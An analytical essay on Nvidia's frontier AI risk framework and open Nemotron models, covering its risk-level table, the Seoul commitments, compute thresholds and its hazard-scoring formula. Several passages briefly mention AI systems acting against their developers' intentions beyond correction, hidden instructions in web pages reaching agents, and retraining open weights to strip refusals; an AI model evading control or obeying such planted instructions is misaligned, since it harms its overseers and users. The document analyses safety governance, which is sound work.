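# Nvidia's frontier AI risk framework and its open Nemotron models

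## Why Nvidia has a frontier AI framework

In *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), the American chipmaker Nvidia describes how it judges the risks of its AI products and what it does to reduce them. The paper is a frontier safety framework, also called a frontier safety policy, in which an AI developer sets out in advance which dangers it will look for in its most capable models and what it will do if it finds one. The best-known examples come from companies whose business is AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia, a hardware company, adapted its framework from a risk process it already had for all its AI products.

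### A chipmaker that also trains models

Nvidia designs the processors on which much of the industry trains and runs AI. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $215.9 billion for fiscal year 2026. In the last quarter of that year, its data center business brought in $62.3 billion of the $68.1 billion total, or about 91 percent.

The company also trains its own models and gives many of them away, most prominently the Nemotron language models. Nvidia's *LLM Info* (2026) describes Nemotron as a family of "open-weight" models, which the company publishes together with training data and recipes. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that a model learns during training. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access can watch how people use the model, block a customer, or withdraw the model. It gives up that control if it publishes the weights, because anyone can then download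 them, run the model on private machines, retrain it and pass on the result. The copies survive even if the company later takes the original down. Simkin and colleagues concede that a downloadable model leaves "fewer opportunities to mitigate potential risks", though they add that its remaining risk is not always higher than that of a complete system.

SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia expands open AI model portfolio and enlists partners for frontier development* (2026) reports that Nvidia wants open models to become a core layer of the AI economy. A plausible motive is that people who run open models need processors, which Nvidia sells.

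Developers train a language model in two main phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. In post-training, the developer teaches it to follow instructions and to refuse some requests. The phases can use quite different data. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June 2026, Nvidia (2026) gives September 2025 as the cutoff for pre-training data and May 2026 for post-training data. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning* (2026) names three kinds of post-training that users might carry out themselves: supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good answers), reinforcement learning (rewarding good answers) and distillation (training on the output of another model). This matters for safety because, if a model refuses to help with a weapon as a result of its post-training, someone who holds the weights can post-train it again to try to remove the refusal.

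Both of those Nvidia descriptions are model cards, the documents that developers publish with their models to state each model's intended use, training, test results and limits. According to Nvidia's sustainability report for fiscal year 2025, more than 500 of its models met the company's own expanded standard, "Model Card++". Under the framework, Nvidia also stores the results of its risk evaluations in these cards.

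A guardrail is software around a model that checks, blocks or changes the model's inputs, outputs or actions while it runs. Nvidia publishes a toolkit for building guardrails, called NeMo Guardrails. Because a guardrail is separate from the model, it is not included with the weights. Simkin and colleagues describe a model file as code and learned parameters with no "additional logic", so whoever downloads the file decides whether to add a guardrail.

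### The Seoul commitments

Large developers had ordinary risk management before anyone wrote a frontier framework. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), the reason to add one is that conventional methods may not be adequate for the most severe, large-scale risks of the most advanced models. Developers also have to prepare for abilities that no model yet has. METR, a research nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, introduced the idea of frontier frameworks in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September.

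That same month Nvidia made its first public pledge on AI safety. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the company with Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability in a second round of voluntary commitments based on "safety, security, and trust".

The more demanding promise, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, came out of an international summit in Seoul. The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments, which were also voluntary, on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) names sixteen signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Samsung, but not Nvidia.

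Each signatory undertook to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The full text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, sets out in eight numbered paragraphs what the companies must do:

- They assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. The assessment covers the context of use and how well the safeguards work, as well as the model's abilities.
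- They set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they mitigate it. They explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples of situations that would cross them.
- They state how they will keep risks within the thresholds, including how they will protect unreleased weights.
- They fix in advance what happens when a model reaches a threshold. Work continues only if the residual risk, meaning what remains after safeguards, would stay below it. In the extreme, they do not develop or deploy the model at all.
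- They keep improving these methods, and they assign roles, responsibilities and resources for carrying them out.
- They report publicly on what they have done, with exceptions for dangerous or commercially sensitive details, and explain what part outsiders play.

The text leaves companies a good deal of discretion. They may base a threshold on a model's abilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or where the model will be used. The last option matters for Nvidia, whose framework sorts products partly by use. The main constraint is that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Companies may also change their approach later if they explain the change publicly.

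Nvidia joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 7 February 2025, three days before the opening of the Paris summit that served as the deadline for publishing a framework. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records an update that day to add organisations, which MLex (2025) identified as Nvidia, the Californian startup Magic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of companies' published frameworks, includes ones from Nvidia and Magic but none from MiniMax or 01.ai.

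### The usual form of a framework

Most frameworks consist of conditional promises. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as excerpted in the December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, is a clear example.

OpenAI's framework begins with a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices with only a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools they could use in 2021. The framework then sets the required safeguards. A model at this level needs robust protections before release, and security controls while OpenAI is still developing it. The third part is a condition for stopping, under which OpenAI commits not to deploy the model until those protections sufficiently reduce the risk. A model would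 reach the higher "Critical" threshold if, for example, it enabled an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. At that level OpenAI requires safeguards during development even if it never plans a release.

The threshold in this example is absolute, meaning that it depends on what a novice can do with the model and doesn't change if a competitor has already released something stronger. Of the twelve policies that METR compared, Nvidia's is one of three without capability thresholds.

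### Nvidia's document

Barnaby Simkin, Nikki Pope, Leon Derczynski and Christopher Parisien wrote the framework. They present it as Nvidia's existing risk framework applied to frontier AI, so the same procedure covers both a program that counts stock in a shop and a general-purpose language model.

Nvidia's framework assesses risk in two steps. While a team is designing a product, a preliminary assessment gives the product one of five risk levels, which determines which parts of the second step the company recommends and which it requires. In the second step, a detailed assessment, the team examines the product's architecture and development, lists the ways it could cause harm, scores each of these hazards, chooses controls and estimates the residual risk. The team compares risks and records trade-offs under headings taken from Nvidia's broader principles for trustworthy AI, which cover privacy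 and bias as well as safety, among other things.

In the abstract, Simkin and colleagues state that frontier models "are not currently under development at NVIDIA", which explains why parts of the text read as plans. For instance, if a model shows frontier capabilities before deployment, Nvidia "will initially restrict access to model weights to essential personnel" and put strict security in place. The word "initially" matters somewhat because Nvidia publishes models for download. The rule delays a release but does not by itself rule one out.

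### Dates and versions

The framework is older than the label "Applicable from August 2025" on its first page suggests. The March edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) already listed it, linked to the same address on Nvidia's website and quoted two passages from it.

The framework may be older than that. Nvidia's sustainability report lists a paper on frontier AI risk among the company's achievements of fiscal year 2025, and links to the same file. That fiscal year ended on 26 January 2025 (Nvidia, 2025). Taken literally, this means the paper was published at least twelve days before the British government added Nvidia to the Seoul list. The report also connects the paper to the American commitments of 2023, not to Seoul. But a sustainability report is a weak source for an exact date, and the only firm conclusion is that the framework was public by March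 2025.

It is harder to tell whether Nvidia changed the text between March and August. The two passages that METR quoted in March, on access to weights and on regular updates, match the current wording. METR's March summary also lists the same four frontier hazards and the same three criteria for assigning a risk level. But METR credited Nvidia with accountability measures and a condition for halting development in its December edition, and with neither in its March edition. Nvidia may have added material in between, or METR may have read the same text more generously. Based on METR's listings alone, I would lean toward the second explanation, because they give version numbers for the revised frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind but none for Nvidia's.

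The same listings show no sign of a 2026 edition. METR's index has a "Last updated" field for four companies that revised their frameworks, but only a publication field for Nvidia. The copy on Nvidia's website is still marked August 2025.

### Two definitions of a frontier model

Nvidia's definition of a frontier model determines which models the framework's frontier requirements apply to. The Seoul commitments define "frontier AI" as highly capable general-purpose models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks and "match or exceed the capabilities ...". Nvidia's definition is close to this in most respects but omits "match", requiring that a model "exceeds the capabilities present in the most advanced models currently in existence".

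If capability were a single number, a new model would count as frontier under the Seoul definition when it matched or exceeded the best existing model, but under Nvidia's only when it exceeded it. Real models may lead in one ability and trail in another, and neither definition explains how to compare them.

The stricter test leaves out models that only "match" existing ones, which is an important omission for a publisher of open weights. A model that anyone can download and retrain gives an attacker something new, even if it is no more capable than one kept on its developer's servers behind monitoring and usage rules. The case for the stricter test is that a second equally capable model seems to add little danger, because anyone who wants to misuse such a model can use the first. That argument assumes the two are equally easy to misuse.

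The phrase "currently in existence" is also a problem. A model that exists cannot exceed every model in existence, because it is one of them. Read literally, the definition covers only models that nobody has built yet. The sensible reading is that Nvidia compares a new model with everyone else's at the time of assessment. Even then, the threshold rises as other developers' models improve, so a developer that always stays slightly behind the leader never builds a frontier model in Nvidia's sense, however dangerous its models become. The Seoul definition has a milder form of this weakness, since it also excludes models that trail the best, while OpenAI's novice test would still cover them.

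The definition also narrows the abstract's statement that Nvidia has no frontier models under development. The statement means only that Nvidia is not building a model that surpasses all others. A model designed to equal the best would be consistent with it but would still fall under the Seoul commitments.

Nvidia has since come closer to saying that it builds frontier models. On 16 March 2026 it announced the Nemotron Coalition, in which it works with Mistral AI, Perplexity, Thinking Machines Lab and other companies to advance open, "frontier-level" models (Nvidia, 2026). Less than three months later, it called Nemotron 3 Ultra "frontier-scale" in the model card. Neither phrase is a measurement, and "scale" may refer only to size. But a "frontier-level" model would match the best models, which is enough to meet the Seoul definition but not Nvidia's.

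## The first assessment: use case, capability and autonomy

When a team makes the preliminary assessment, there may be no finished model to test, so it scores the plan for the product: the industry the product is for, the kind of task it performs, and how much it does without a person. Each answer carries a score from 1 to 5. Simkin and colleagues give these examples for each score and describe the list as non-exhaustive ("MR" stands for model risk):

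| | MR1 | MR2 | MR3 | MR4 | MR5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Intended use** | No intended industry; entertainment; retail | Agriculture; education; financial services; manufacturing | Transportation; healthcare; politics; robotics | Security and defense | (no entry) |
| **Capabilities** | Machine translation; recommendation; clustering; object detection | Text generation; visual reasoning; synthesis of images or speech | Image manipulation; molecule discovery | Wide variety of distinct capabilities; biometric identification | Wide variety of undefined capabilities |
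| **Autonomy** | Inference API | Deterministic agent | Non-deterministic agent | Autonomous agent with human oversight | Autonomous agent without user approval |

An inference API lets a user or program send a request to a model and get the output back. An agent also acts, for example by running other software. Simkin and colleagues do not define the kinds of agent in the bottom row, but Nvidia's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security*, a post for software developers, has a similar scale. On that scale, a deterministic system always makes the same calls to models in the same order. A weakly autonomous system lets a model choose between paths at fixed points. A fully autonomous system lets the model choose its tools freely, revise its plan and decide when to stop.

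### The highest score counts

A product's risk level is the highest of its three scores. Simkin and colleagues describe three products that rely on object detection, or finding things in an image. They say which products are riskier but don't work out the risk levels, which can be read from the table.

In the simplest case, a shop uses a model to monitor its stock. Retail and object detection each score 1. If the model only reports what it finds, its autonomy also scores 1, and the product is at MR1.

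A hospital could use the same type of model to detect surgical instruments. The capability score is still 1, and so is the autonomy score if the software again only reports. But healthcare scores 3 because, according to Simkin and colleagues, a mistake here directly affects a patient's safety. That score puts the product at MR3.

The remaining product monitors people entering a shop and acts without user approval. It scores 1 for retail, 1 for object detection and 5 for autonomy, so the rule puts it at MR5. Simkin and colleagues place frontier models at the same level, because such models may have "potential adversarial capabilities" and operate in an undefined domain. The shop monitor therefore gets the same rating as a general-purpose model that surpasses every other in existence, and a higher one than a military system with a human overseer, which would normally be at MR4. Simkin and colleagues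 claim only that the autonomous shop monitor is riskier than a supervised one, since its errors could lead to "unauthorized interventions". They give no example of such an intervention, but locking out a customer would be one.

The stock monitor stays at MR1 only if it is not an agent. Simkin and colleagues call it relatively low risk "especially if it operates under human supervision", yet the table gives an autonomous agent with human oversight a 4. If the monitor also reordered goods by a fixed procedure, it would presumably be a deterministic agent at MR2. If it chose what to order autonomously while a manager watched, it would be at MR4.

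Taking the highest score is better than averaging in one respect, because two low scores cannot offset a high one. But it also means that risks do not add up. Suppose a hospital used a non-deterministic agent to discover new drug molecules. The agent would score 3 in every row and be rated MR3, the same as the instrument detector, which scores 3 in only one row. Extra autonomy also makes no difference unless its score exceeds the others. A hospital product that changed from an inference API into a non-deterministic agent would stay at MR3, although Simkin and colleagues write that greater autonomy raises a product's overall risk category.

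The rule also pushes products toward higher levels, because a product gets a low level only if all three of its scores are low. Four possible scores for use case and five each for capability and autonomy make 100 combinations. One of them leads to MR1, 7 to MR2, 19 to MR3, 37 to MR4 and 36 to MR5. Real products won't be spread evenly over the combinations, so these counts can't be used to predict how Nvidia's catalogue would divide.

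The level determines how much documentation and approval a product needs, up to review by an independent committee at MR5. Simkin and colleagues also describe it as "correlated to the maximum permissible harm", but they do not say how much harm any level permits or whether a higher level permits more or less. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) infer that Nvidia would tolerate different amounts of risk in a shop and in a hospital, and note that the company never states either amount.

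### Lowering and raising a level

A team cannot lower the initial level with ordinary safeguards. Simkin and colleagues give the example of an automated vehicle's perception module, which recognises what is around the car. It stays at MR3 "even with perfect perception and redundancy measures in place". This is sensible because the initial level determines how closely Nvidia will examine the product. If a team could lower the level by promising good safeguards, it could avoid the examination that would show whether they work. The team gets credit for safeguards in the detailed assessment, when it estimates residual risk.

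There is one exception. A team can move a model from MR5 to MR4 by restricting its use, which takes three steps:

1. It defines the model's "operational design domain", meaning the specific conditions in which the product is supposed to work.
2. It evaluates the quality of the model under those conditions.
3. It technically restricts the model so that it can be used only under the conditions of the evaluation.

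For instance, a team might use a general-purpose model to sort insurance claims, test it on claims and block every other kind of request.

The exception fits the general rule if a restriction changes a product's job, rather than making it better at the same job as a safeguard does. An automated vehicle that sees better still belongs to the transportation industry. But confining a general-purpose model to known tasks changes its entry in the table from a wide variety of "undefined" capabilities to something narrower. On this reading, the claims sorter might even drop to MR2, the score for both text generation and financial services. Simkin and colleagues mention only the step from MR5 to MR4 and don't say whether a team may lower the score further.

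In practice, a team could call the same measure a typical mitigation, which leaves the level unchanged, or a use restriction, which lowers it. A filter that blocks everything except insurance claims could be either. Simkin and colleagues list limits on a model's inputs, limits on its autonomy and human review of important decisions among the controls for the detailed assessment, but all three could also change a product's entry in the table. The requirement to test the model within the restricted conditions helps to separate the two categories. But there is no standard for how hard a restriction must be to bypass, and users sometimes persuade language models to ignore their instructions.

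The exception is also of little use for models that Nvidia offers for download, because users can run the weights without the software that enforces the restriction. Nvidia can legally forbid some uses in a licence, but the exception calls for a technical restriction. It works best for models that Nvidia runs on its own servers or builds into a machine.

Levels can also rise. Nvidia reviews its assessments periodically and repeats them if the technology matures, someone significantly modifies a component, operating conditions change, or a hazard occurs with high severity or frequency. Simkin and colleagues call these triggers "pre-defined thresholds", but give no numbers for them. In their example, a product's level rises from MR3 to MR4 when its use changes from transportation to defense, and the team must meet the MR4 requirements before it releases the latest version.

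This procedure works if Nvidia decides on the change and has not yet released the new version. With an open-weight model, the user often makes the change. A military contractor could download a perception model for cars and put it in a drone, or a programmer could build an autonomous agent around a model that Nvidia assessed as an inference API. Nvidia might never hear of such changes. Even if it did, the new requirements would apply to its next release and not to the copies already in use.

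### Problems with the three rows

The most surprising entry in the table is "no intended industry", which scores 1, the same as retail and entertainment. A model without an intended industry can be used in any industry, including healthcare and defense, so one might expect it to get the highest score given to any industry where someone could plausibly use it.

The capability row makes up for this in very general models but not in narrow ones. A frontier model has no intended industry, but its undefined capabilities still bring it to MR5. An object detector that Nvidia publishes for hospitals is at MR3, but the same detector is at MR1 if Nvidia publishes it for no one in particular, even though hospitals can still download it. A team that names a sensitive use therefore gets more scrutiny than one that leaves the use open, which is the wrong incentive for a company that gives models away.

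The capability row has a different weakness in that it lists kinds of task without accounting for how well a model performs them or how much harm it could do by performing them. "Text generation" scores 2 whether the model completes sentences in emails or gives expert advice on growing a virus, and "molecule discovery" scores 3 whether or not the model can design poisons.

By contrast, *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, concerns a level of dangerous skill. Its test, much like OpenAI's for novices, is whether a model can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat. The word "significantly" is open to argument, but evaluators can design an experiment around the test, for example by giving novices a task with and without the model. Such an experiment would not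 change a model's score in Nvidia's capability row.

Starting with a list of task types is reasonable because a team can use it during design, before there is a model to test. The framework also provides for tests of dangerous abilities later. But the first level affects how thorough the later work has to be. If developers wrongly expect a text generator to be harmless, it starts at MR2, where Nvidia requires less. The framework would handle this better if a dangerous test result automatically raised the level. Its triggers for reassessment include changes in technology and hazards that occur, but they don't explicitly include test results.

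The line between MR4 and MR5 is the hardest to apply. A "wide variety of distinct capabilities" scores 4 and a "wide variety of undefined capabilities" scores 5, but the framework gives no test to tell them apart. Capabilities could naturally be read as distinct if the team can list them in advance and evaluate each one, and undefined if users decide what the model is for. On that reading, nearly every general-purpose chatbot would be at MR5, since its users ask it for whatever they like. But a team could also list the chatbot's main functions, such as translation, coding and summarising, call them distinct and score it 4. Or it could describe all of them as text generation and claim a score of 2, though that would go against the rule that the highest score counts.

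Simkin and colleagues add to the difficulty by also calling the MR5 threshold "frontier models". Their definition also requires a frontier model to surpass every existing one, while the table is based only on the variety of capabilities. This difference matters a good deal for the Nemotron models, because a general-purpose model that trails the leaders belongs at MR5 according to the table but isn't a frontier model according to the definition.

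An outsider would struggle to check such a judgement. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts in late 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 to 2. The experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (an average of 1.56), and almost as strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54). Both points apply here, because the team that describes a product's capabilities also wants to release it.

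The best criticism of the autonomy row comes from Nvidia's own security post, where the company writes that rising autonomy levels "do not inherently represent increasing risk". Most of the risk comes from the tools a system can use, such as those for making purchases, sending email or moving a robot. If a system has no sensitive tools, the main danger from someone manipulating its model is misinformation, however complex the system is. Even a fully autonomous system may be relatively low-risk if it has no such tools and its output is checked before use.

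Two versions of the shop-entry monitor could both choose on their own which cameras to check, but one only updates a visitor count while the other can lock the doors. The post treats them very differently, but the table puts both at MR5 if they act without user approval, because it has no row for tools.

Autonomy is still worth scoring because it is a fair measure of how difficult a product is to assess, and it makes sense to give difficult products more scrutiny. According to the post, a fully autonomous system can loop back and take further steps, so the number of possible paths through it grows exponentially. Developers then find it very hard to trace where untrusted data, such as a web page with hidden instructions for the model, might end up. In a fixed sequence, they can follow the data by hand. Without information about a product's tools, however, autonomy is a poor measure of how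 much harm the product could do.

### Nvidia's case against compute thresholds

Governments have mostly used a different first filter, the amount of computation that goes into training a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetic step. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (Ansari, 2026, *Beyond Training*). An American executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

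Simkin and colleagues devote two sentences to comparing their simplified method with compute thresholds. They admit that the method has "known challenges around reliability", which they don't name, but they believe that use, capability and autonomy are "a more effective proxy for risk than relying on compute thresholds". A footnote cites the Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, but that brief does not compare the two. It leaves the benefits and shortcomings of different kinds of threshold to later briefs, and advises developers to define clear capability or risk thresholds, which Nvidia has not done.

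One of the later briefs, Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), supports Nvidia in part. It describes compute as an imperfect proxy, useful at best as an initial filter, since a small model may be dangerous and a large one harmless. It also warns that capability thresholds alone may miss how people will use a system after release, which is a reason to include a row for use. But it favors a compromise that sets thresholds for specific dangerous capabilities, whereas Nvidia lists types of tasks.

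Nvidia gives no argument for its view, but other sources provide a fairly strong one. Compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article that generally supports such thresholds, cites research finding that every nine months, better algorithms improve performance about as much as doubling the training budget would. If that pace continued for three years, a developer could match today's performance with a sixteenth of the compute, and a fixed threshold would miss the resulting model.

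Developers can also move computation from training to use. A model may give better answers if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and selects the best. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that would need 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in one that does more work per answer. The first model would be above the EU's threshold and the second well below it. Retraining an existing model also takes little compute. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute of pre-training.

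The most important point in Nvidia's favor is that its assessment can reflect differences in risk that training compute misses. The stock monitor and the surgical-instrument detector could be the same model, trained with the same compute, but a mistake by the detector could injure a patient. Ansari makes a related point about autonomy: a modest model can become a powerful agent once developers connect it to tools and give it a lasting memory. In both cases, the level Nvidia assigns could change even though training compute would not. A filter that ignored these differences would be of little use to a company that sells products for shops, hospitals and cars.

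The case for compute is that it can be measured. The law article describes it as objective, quantifiable, possible to estimate before training and verifiable afterwards. It can therefore be used as early as Nvidia's preliminary assessment, with much less room for judgement. There is no agreed standard for what to include, and many estimates count only the final pre-training run, whereas the EU also counts fine-tuning and producing synthetic data. Even so, two auditors with the same records and the same counting rule should get about the same number, but they could easily disagree on whether a model's capabilities are "distinct" or "undefined".

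Compute can also draw attention to abilities that nobody planned. Nvidia's capability row depends on what a team designed a model to do, but large models sometimes do things their developers did not expect. The law article gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, whose early versions could barely do arithmetic until performance jumped at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the way evaluators score the tests. Whatever the cause, a large training run is a reason to look for unexpected abilities. I think this is the best argument against dropping compute altogether.

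 Nvidia's table contains no equivalent warning unless the team already describes the model as very general.

Experts disagree about how to use compute. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, respondents were more divided over whether some thresholds should be based on compute than over any other statement. People outside the private sector tended to agree that compute should identify systems for further scrutiny, with an average of 0.79, while people in the private sector leaned slightly against it, at −0.17. But respondents widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable. In a public consultation that accompanied the survey, 14 of the 45 participants proposed thresholds based on deployment context or number of users, and 11 proposed basing them on autonomy. These proposals give some independent support to two of Nvidia's three rows.

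Few defenders of compute thresholds want to rely on them in the way Nvidia's sentence implies. The law article recommends them as a filter that triggers closer examination, and despite his criticisms, Ansari also considers them useful for this. The preliminary assessment is also a filter, so Nvidia could use both. It could, for example, start every model above a certain amount of training compute at MR4 or MR5 and keep using the three rows for the rest. Small models in dangerous settings would still get a high level because of their use or autonomy, and a team could no longer keep a very large model at a low level by describing its purpose narrowly.

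## The detailed assessment and its 64-point hazard score

Nvidia requires a detailed assessment for products at MR4 or MR5. At MR3, engineers must document their safeguards and test results, and at the two lowest levels only the test results. Simkin and colleagues divide the detailed assessment into five steps: use case specification, hazard identification, risk analysis, risk mitigation and risk evaluation. They write that engineers already have mature methods for safety and security, and that the challenge is to adapt these methods to matters such as privacy and bias so that all risks can be compared directly. The assessment therefore uses a single formula to score every hazard from 1 to 64.

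Nvidia fits the five steps into a "V-model" of development. The left arm of the V runs down from requirements to detailed design, and the right arm runs back up through testing, with one test phase for each design phase. Systems, models and datasets each have a separate V, and teams go through them repeatedly as a product matures or new hazards become known.

### The product and its operating conditions

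The use case specification describes a product's objectives, architecture, development process and operational design domain, including the people the product affects. How a team describes the domain depends on the data. For a model that processes images, the description covers what the surroundings look like.

A team working on the hospital's instrument detector might list the lighting, the camera angles and the types of instrument, then collect test images for each. Simkin and colleagues also ask teams to identify any condition that affects the model's predictions but that they can't measure or haven't labelled. Suppose blood on an instrument makes it harder to detect, but nobody has marked which test images show blood. The team then can't tell how well the detector works on bloody instruments, and should record this as a limitation of the evaluation.

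The operational design domain comes from automated driving. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes using it more widely for AI and compares this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements. Nobody has a standard way to approve a "generic" vehicle for every purpose. The paper concludes that a general-purpose model needs a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

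Nvidia's teams first decide whether the product is a system, meaning a set of components that together provide a complete service, typically with a clear purpose. A robot is a system, but a model file or a container (a model packaged with the software it needs to run) is not. If a system has a well-defined use, the team can apply controls to the system, the model and the data. If a model has no specific use, the team applies controls only to the model and the data, and records its assumptions and the model's known limitations in the model card for customers who build the model into their own products.

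Nvidia treats its web-based inference APIs as a hybrid. It doesn't class them as normal systems because they have no clear intended use or cannot influence their environment. But Nvidia runs them on its own servers, so the assessment can account for controls such as recording use and limiting the number of requests.

Leaving part of the work to customers is reasonable if the customer is, for example, a hospital whose safety engineers know its operating rooms far better than Nvidia does. It works badly for deliberate misuse, because someone who downloads a model to commit fraud will not carry out a risk assessment.

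### Finding the hazards

For the second step, Nvidia keeps a repository of potential hazards and maps them to "assets", the parts of a product they concern. It compiled the repository from stakeholder consultation, market data and incident reports in four databases, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor.

Past incidents are a good guide to a familiar product in a familiar setting, but they can't include a kind of harm that AI has never caused. Simkin and colleagues accept this limit. They consider the repository suitable for models with well-defined capabilities and a known use, and write that for frontier models they also need to consider "speculative risks that may or may not be present". Nvidia plans to look for these by stress-testing such models against extreme but plausible scenarios. The framework names four hazards in particular:

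- **Cyber offence:** someone uses AI to discover or exploit weaknesses in computer systems.
- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:** AI helps someone to develop or use weapons of mass destruction.
- **Persuasion and manipulation:** AI-generated content serves influence operations, spreads disinformation or erodes democratic values.
- **Discrimination at scale:** AI systems produce biased or unlawfully discriminatory results.

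The list does not include loss of control, the risk that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they can't correct or stop it. Stelling and colleagues found no justification for leaving it out. The omission is odd because Nvidia addresses elements of this risk elsewhere. The preliminary assessment gives the highest autonomy score to agents that act without approval, and the suggested controls include preventing a model from setting itself new sub-goals or carrying out long tasks. Nvidia does not present the four hazards as a complete list, so a team could add loss of control, but it isn't required to.

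In October 2026, Nvidia and Microsoft published a separate taxonomy of the risks businesses take on when they deploy open-weight models, according to Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026).

### The formula

The third step, risk analysis, gives each hazard a score for its likelihood, severity and observability:

**Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)**

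The first bracket is severity and the second is observability. A high score is always bad, so a hazard that is easy to detect gets a low score for detectability. The table lists the possible values and some of the controls Nvidia suggests for lowering each one.

| Term | Possible scores | Suggested controls |
|---|---|---|
| **Frequency** | Very low probability 1; low 2; medium 3; high 4 | Guardrails; filtering of training data |
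| **Duration** | Transient 0.5; intermittent 1; permanent 2 | Incident protocols; return to an earlier version; safety drills |
| **Speed of onset** | Gradual or cumulative 0.5; rapid 1; instantaneous 2 | Human approval of decisions; caps on requests; identity checks |
| **Detectability** | Easily detectable 0.5; hard to detect 1; latent faults 2 | Watermarks; repeated testing |
| **Predictability** | Localized 0.5; uniform 1; random 2 | Limits on inputs, autonomy and tools; licence terms |

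The lowest possible score is 1 × (0.5 + 0.5) × (0.5 + 0.5) = 1, for a hazard that is very unlikely, brief, gradual, easy to detect and localized. The highest is 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 64, for one that is likely, permanent, instantaneous, hidden and random. The five terms have 324 possible combinations, which produce only 36 different scores, most of them low. Only 18 combinations score above 32, and no score falls between 48 and 64.

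Suppose the hospital's detector sometimes misses an instrument under one particular lamp. A team might judge the probability low (2), the duration intermittent (1), the onset instantaneous (2), the failure hard to detect (1) and its pattern localized (0.5). The score is then 2 × (1 + 2) × (1 + 0.5) = 9. If the misses occurred at random instead, the score would double to 18. The higher score makes sense because staff could replace a bad lamp, but they can't prepare for random misses.

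Simkin and colleagues argue that the exact quantity of an individual risk "does not provide much insight" because people perceive risk differently. They consider it far more valuable to know how risks compare across models and types of harm. Engineers can use these comparisons to make trade-offs. For example, a company that stores users' prompts can detect misuse more easily, but storing them also creates a privacy hazard. If the misuse and privacy hazards are scored on the same scale, the team at least has to state which it considers worse.

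Scores are comparable only if different teams would score the same hazard similarly. The framework doesn't define the verbal categories, so each team must decide for itself what counts as a "low" probability or a "rapid" onset. Stelling and colleagues found it unclear how Nvidia arrives at the component scores.

Frequency is the most troublesome term because the framework gives no unit for it. A failure that happens once in a million requests would happen about ten times a day in a service that answers ten million requests daily. One team could reasonably give it a 1 based on the rate per request, and another a 4 based on the daily count, which would change the final score by a factor of four.

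The formula also doesn't match the definition of risk just before it. The definition includes "controllability", meaning how well people can control or detect an event, but the formula contains only detectability and predictability. People may see a harm coming and still be unable to stop it, as when someone openly misuses a downloaded model.

### What severity leaves out

Nvidia's severity score covers only how long an event lasts and how quickly it begins. It leaves out how many people the event harms and how badly, which most discussions of risk count as part of severity.

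A program that instantly and permanently deletes one person's family photographs gets the maximum severity score of 4. A man-made epidemic that kills a million people can't score higher, and it might score lower because it spreads over weeks or months. If a team judged the onset gradual, the severity would be 2 + 0.5 = 2.5.

Nvidia's own list of frontier hazards has the same problem. Discrimination "at scale" differs from ordinary discrimination in the number of people it affects, which the formula doesn't include. The erosion of democratic values would presumably be gradual or cumulative, in which case its severity could not exceed 2.5 either.

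Frequency partly captures the number of victims when the harm consists of many separate events, such as a hiring model unfairly rejecting thousands of applicants, but not when a single event has many victims. Nvidia uses "localized" as a value for predictability, alongside "uniform" and "random", so the word more likely describes where failures occur than how far a harm spreads. Even if it did describe the spread of harm, the difference between localized and random is only 1.5 points within one bracket.

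The score can rank an unlikely catastrophe equal to a frequent pricing error. If a team considers a disaster very unlikely but gives the other four terms their worst values because it would be permanent, instantaneous, hidden and random, the disaster scores 1 × 4 × 4 = 16. If a shop's chatbot often quotes the wrong price, and the team rates the probability high and gives the other four terms their middle value of 1, that hazard also scores 4 × 2 × 2 = 16.

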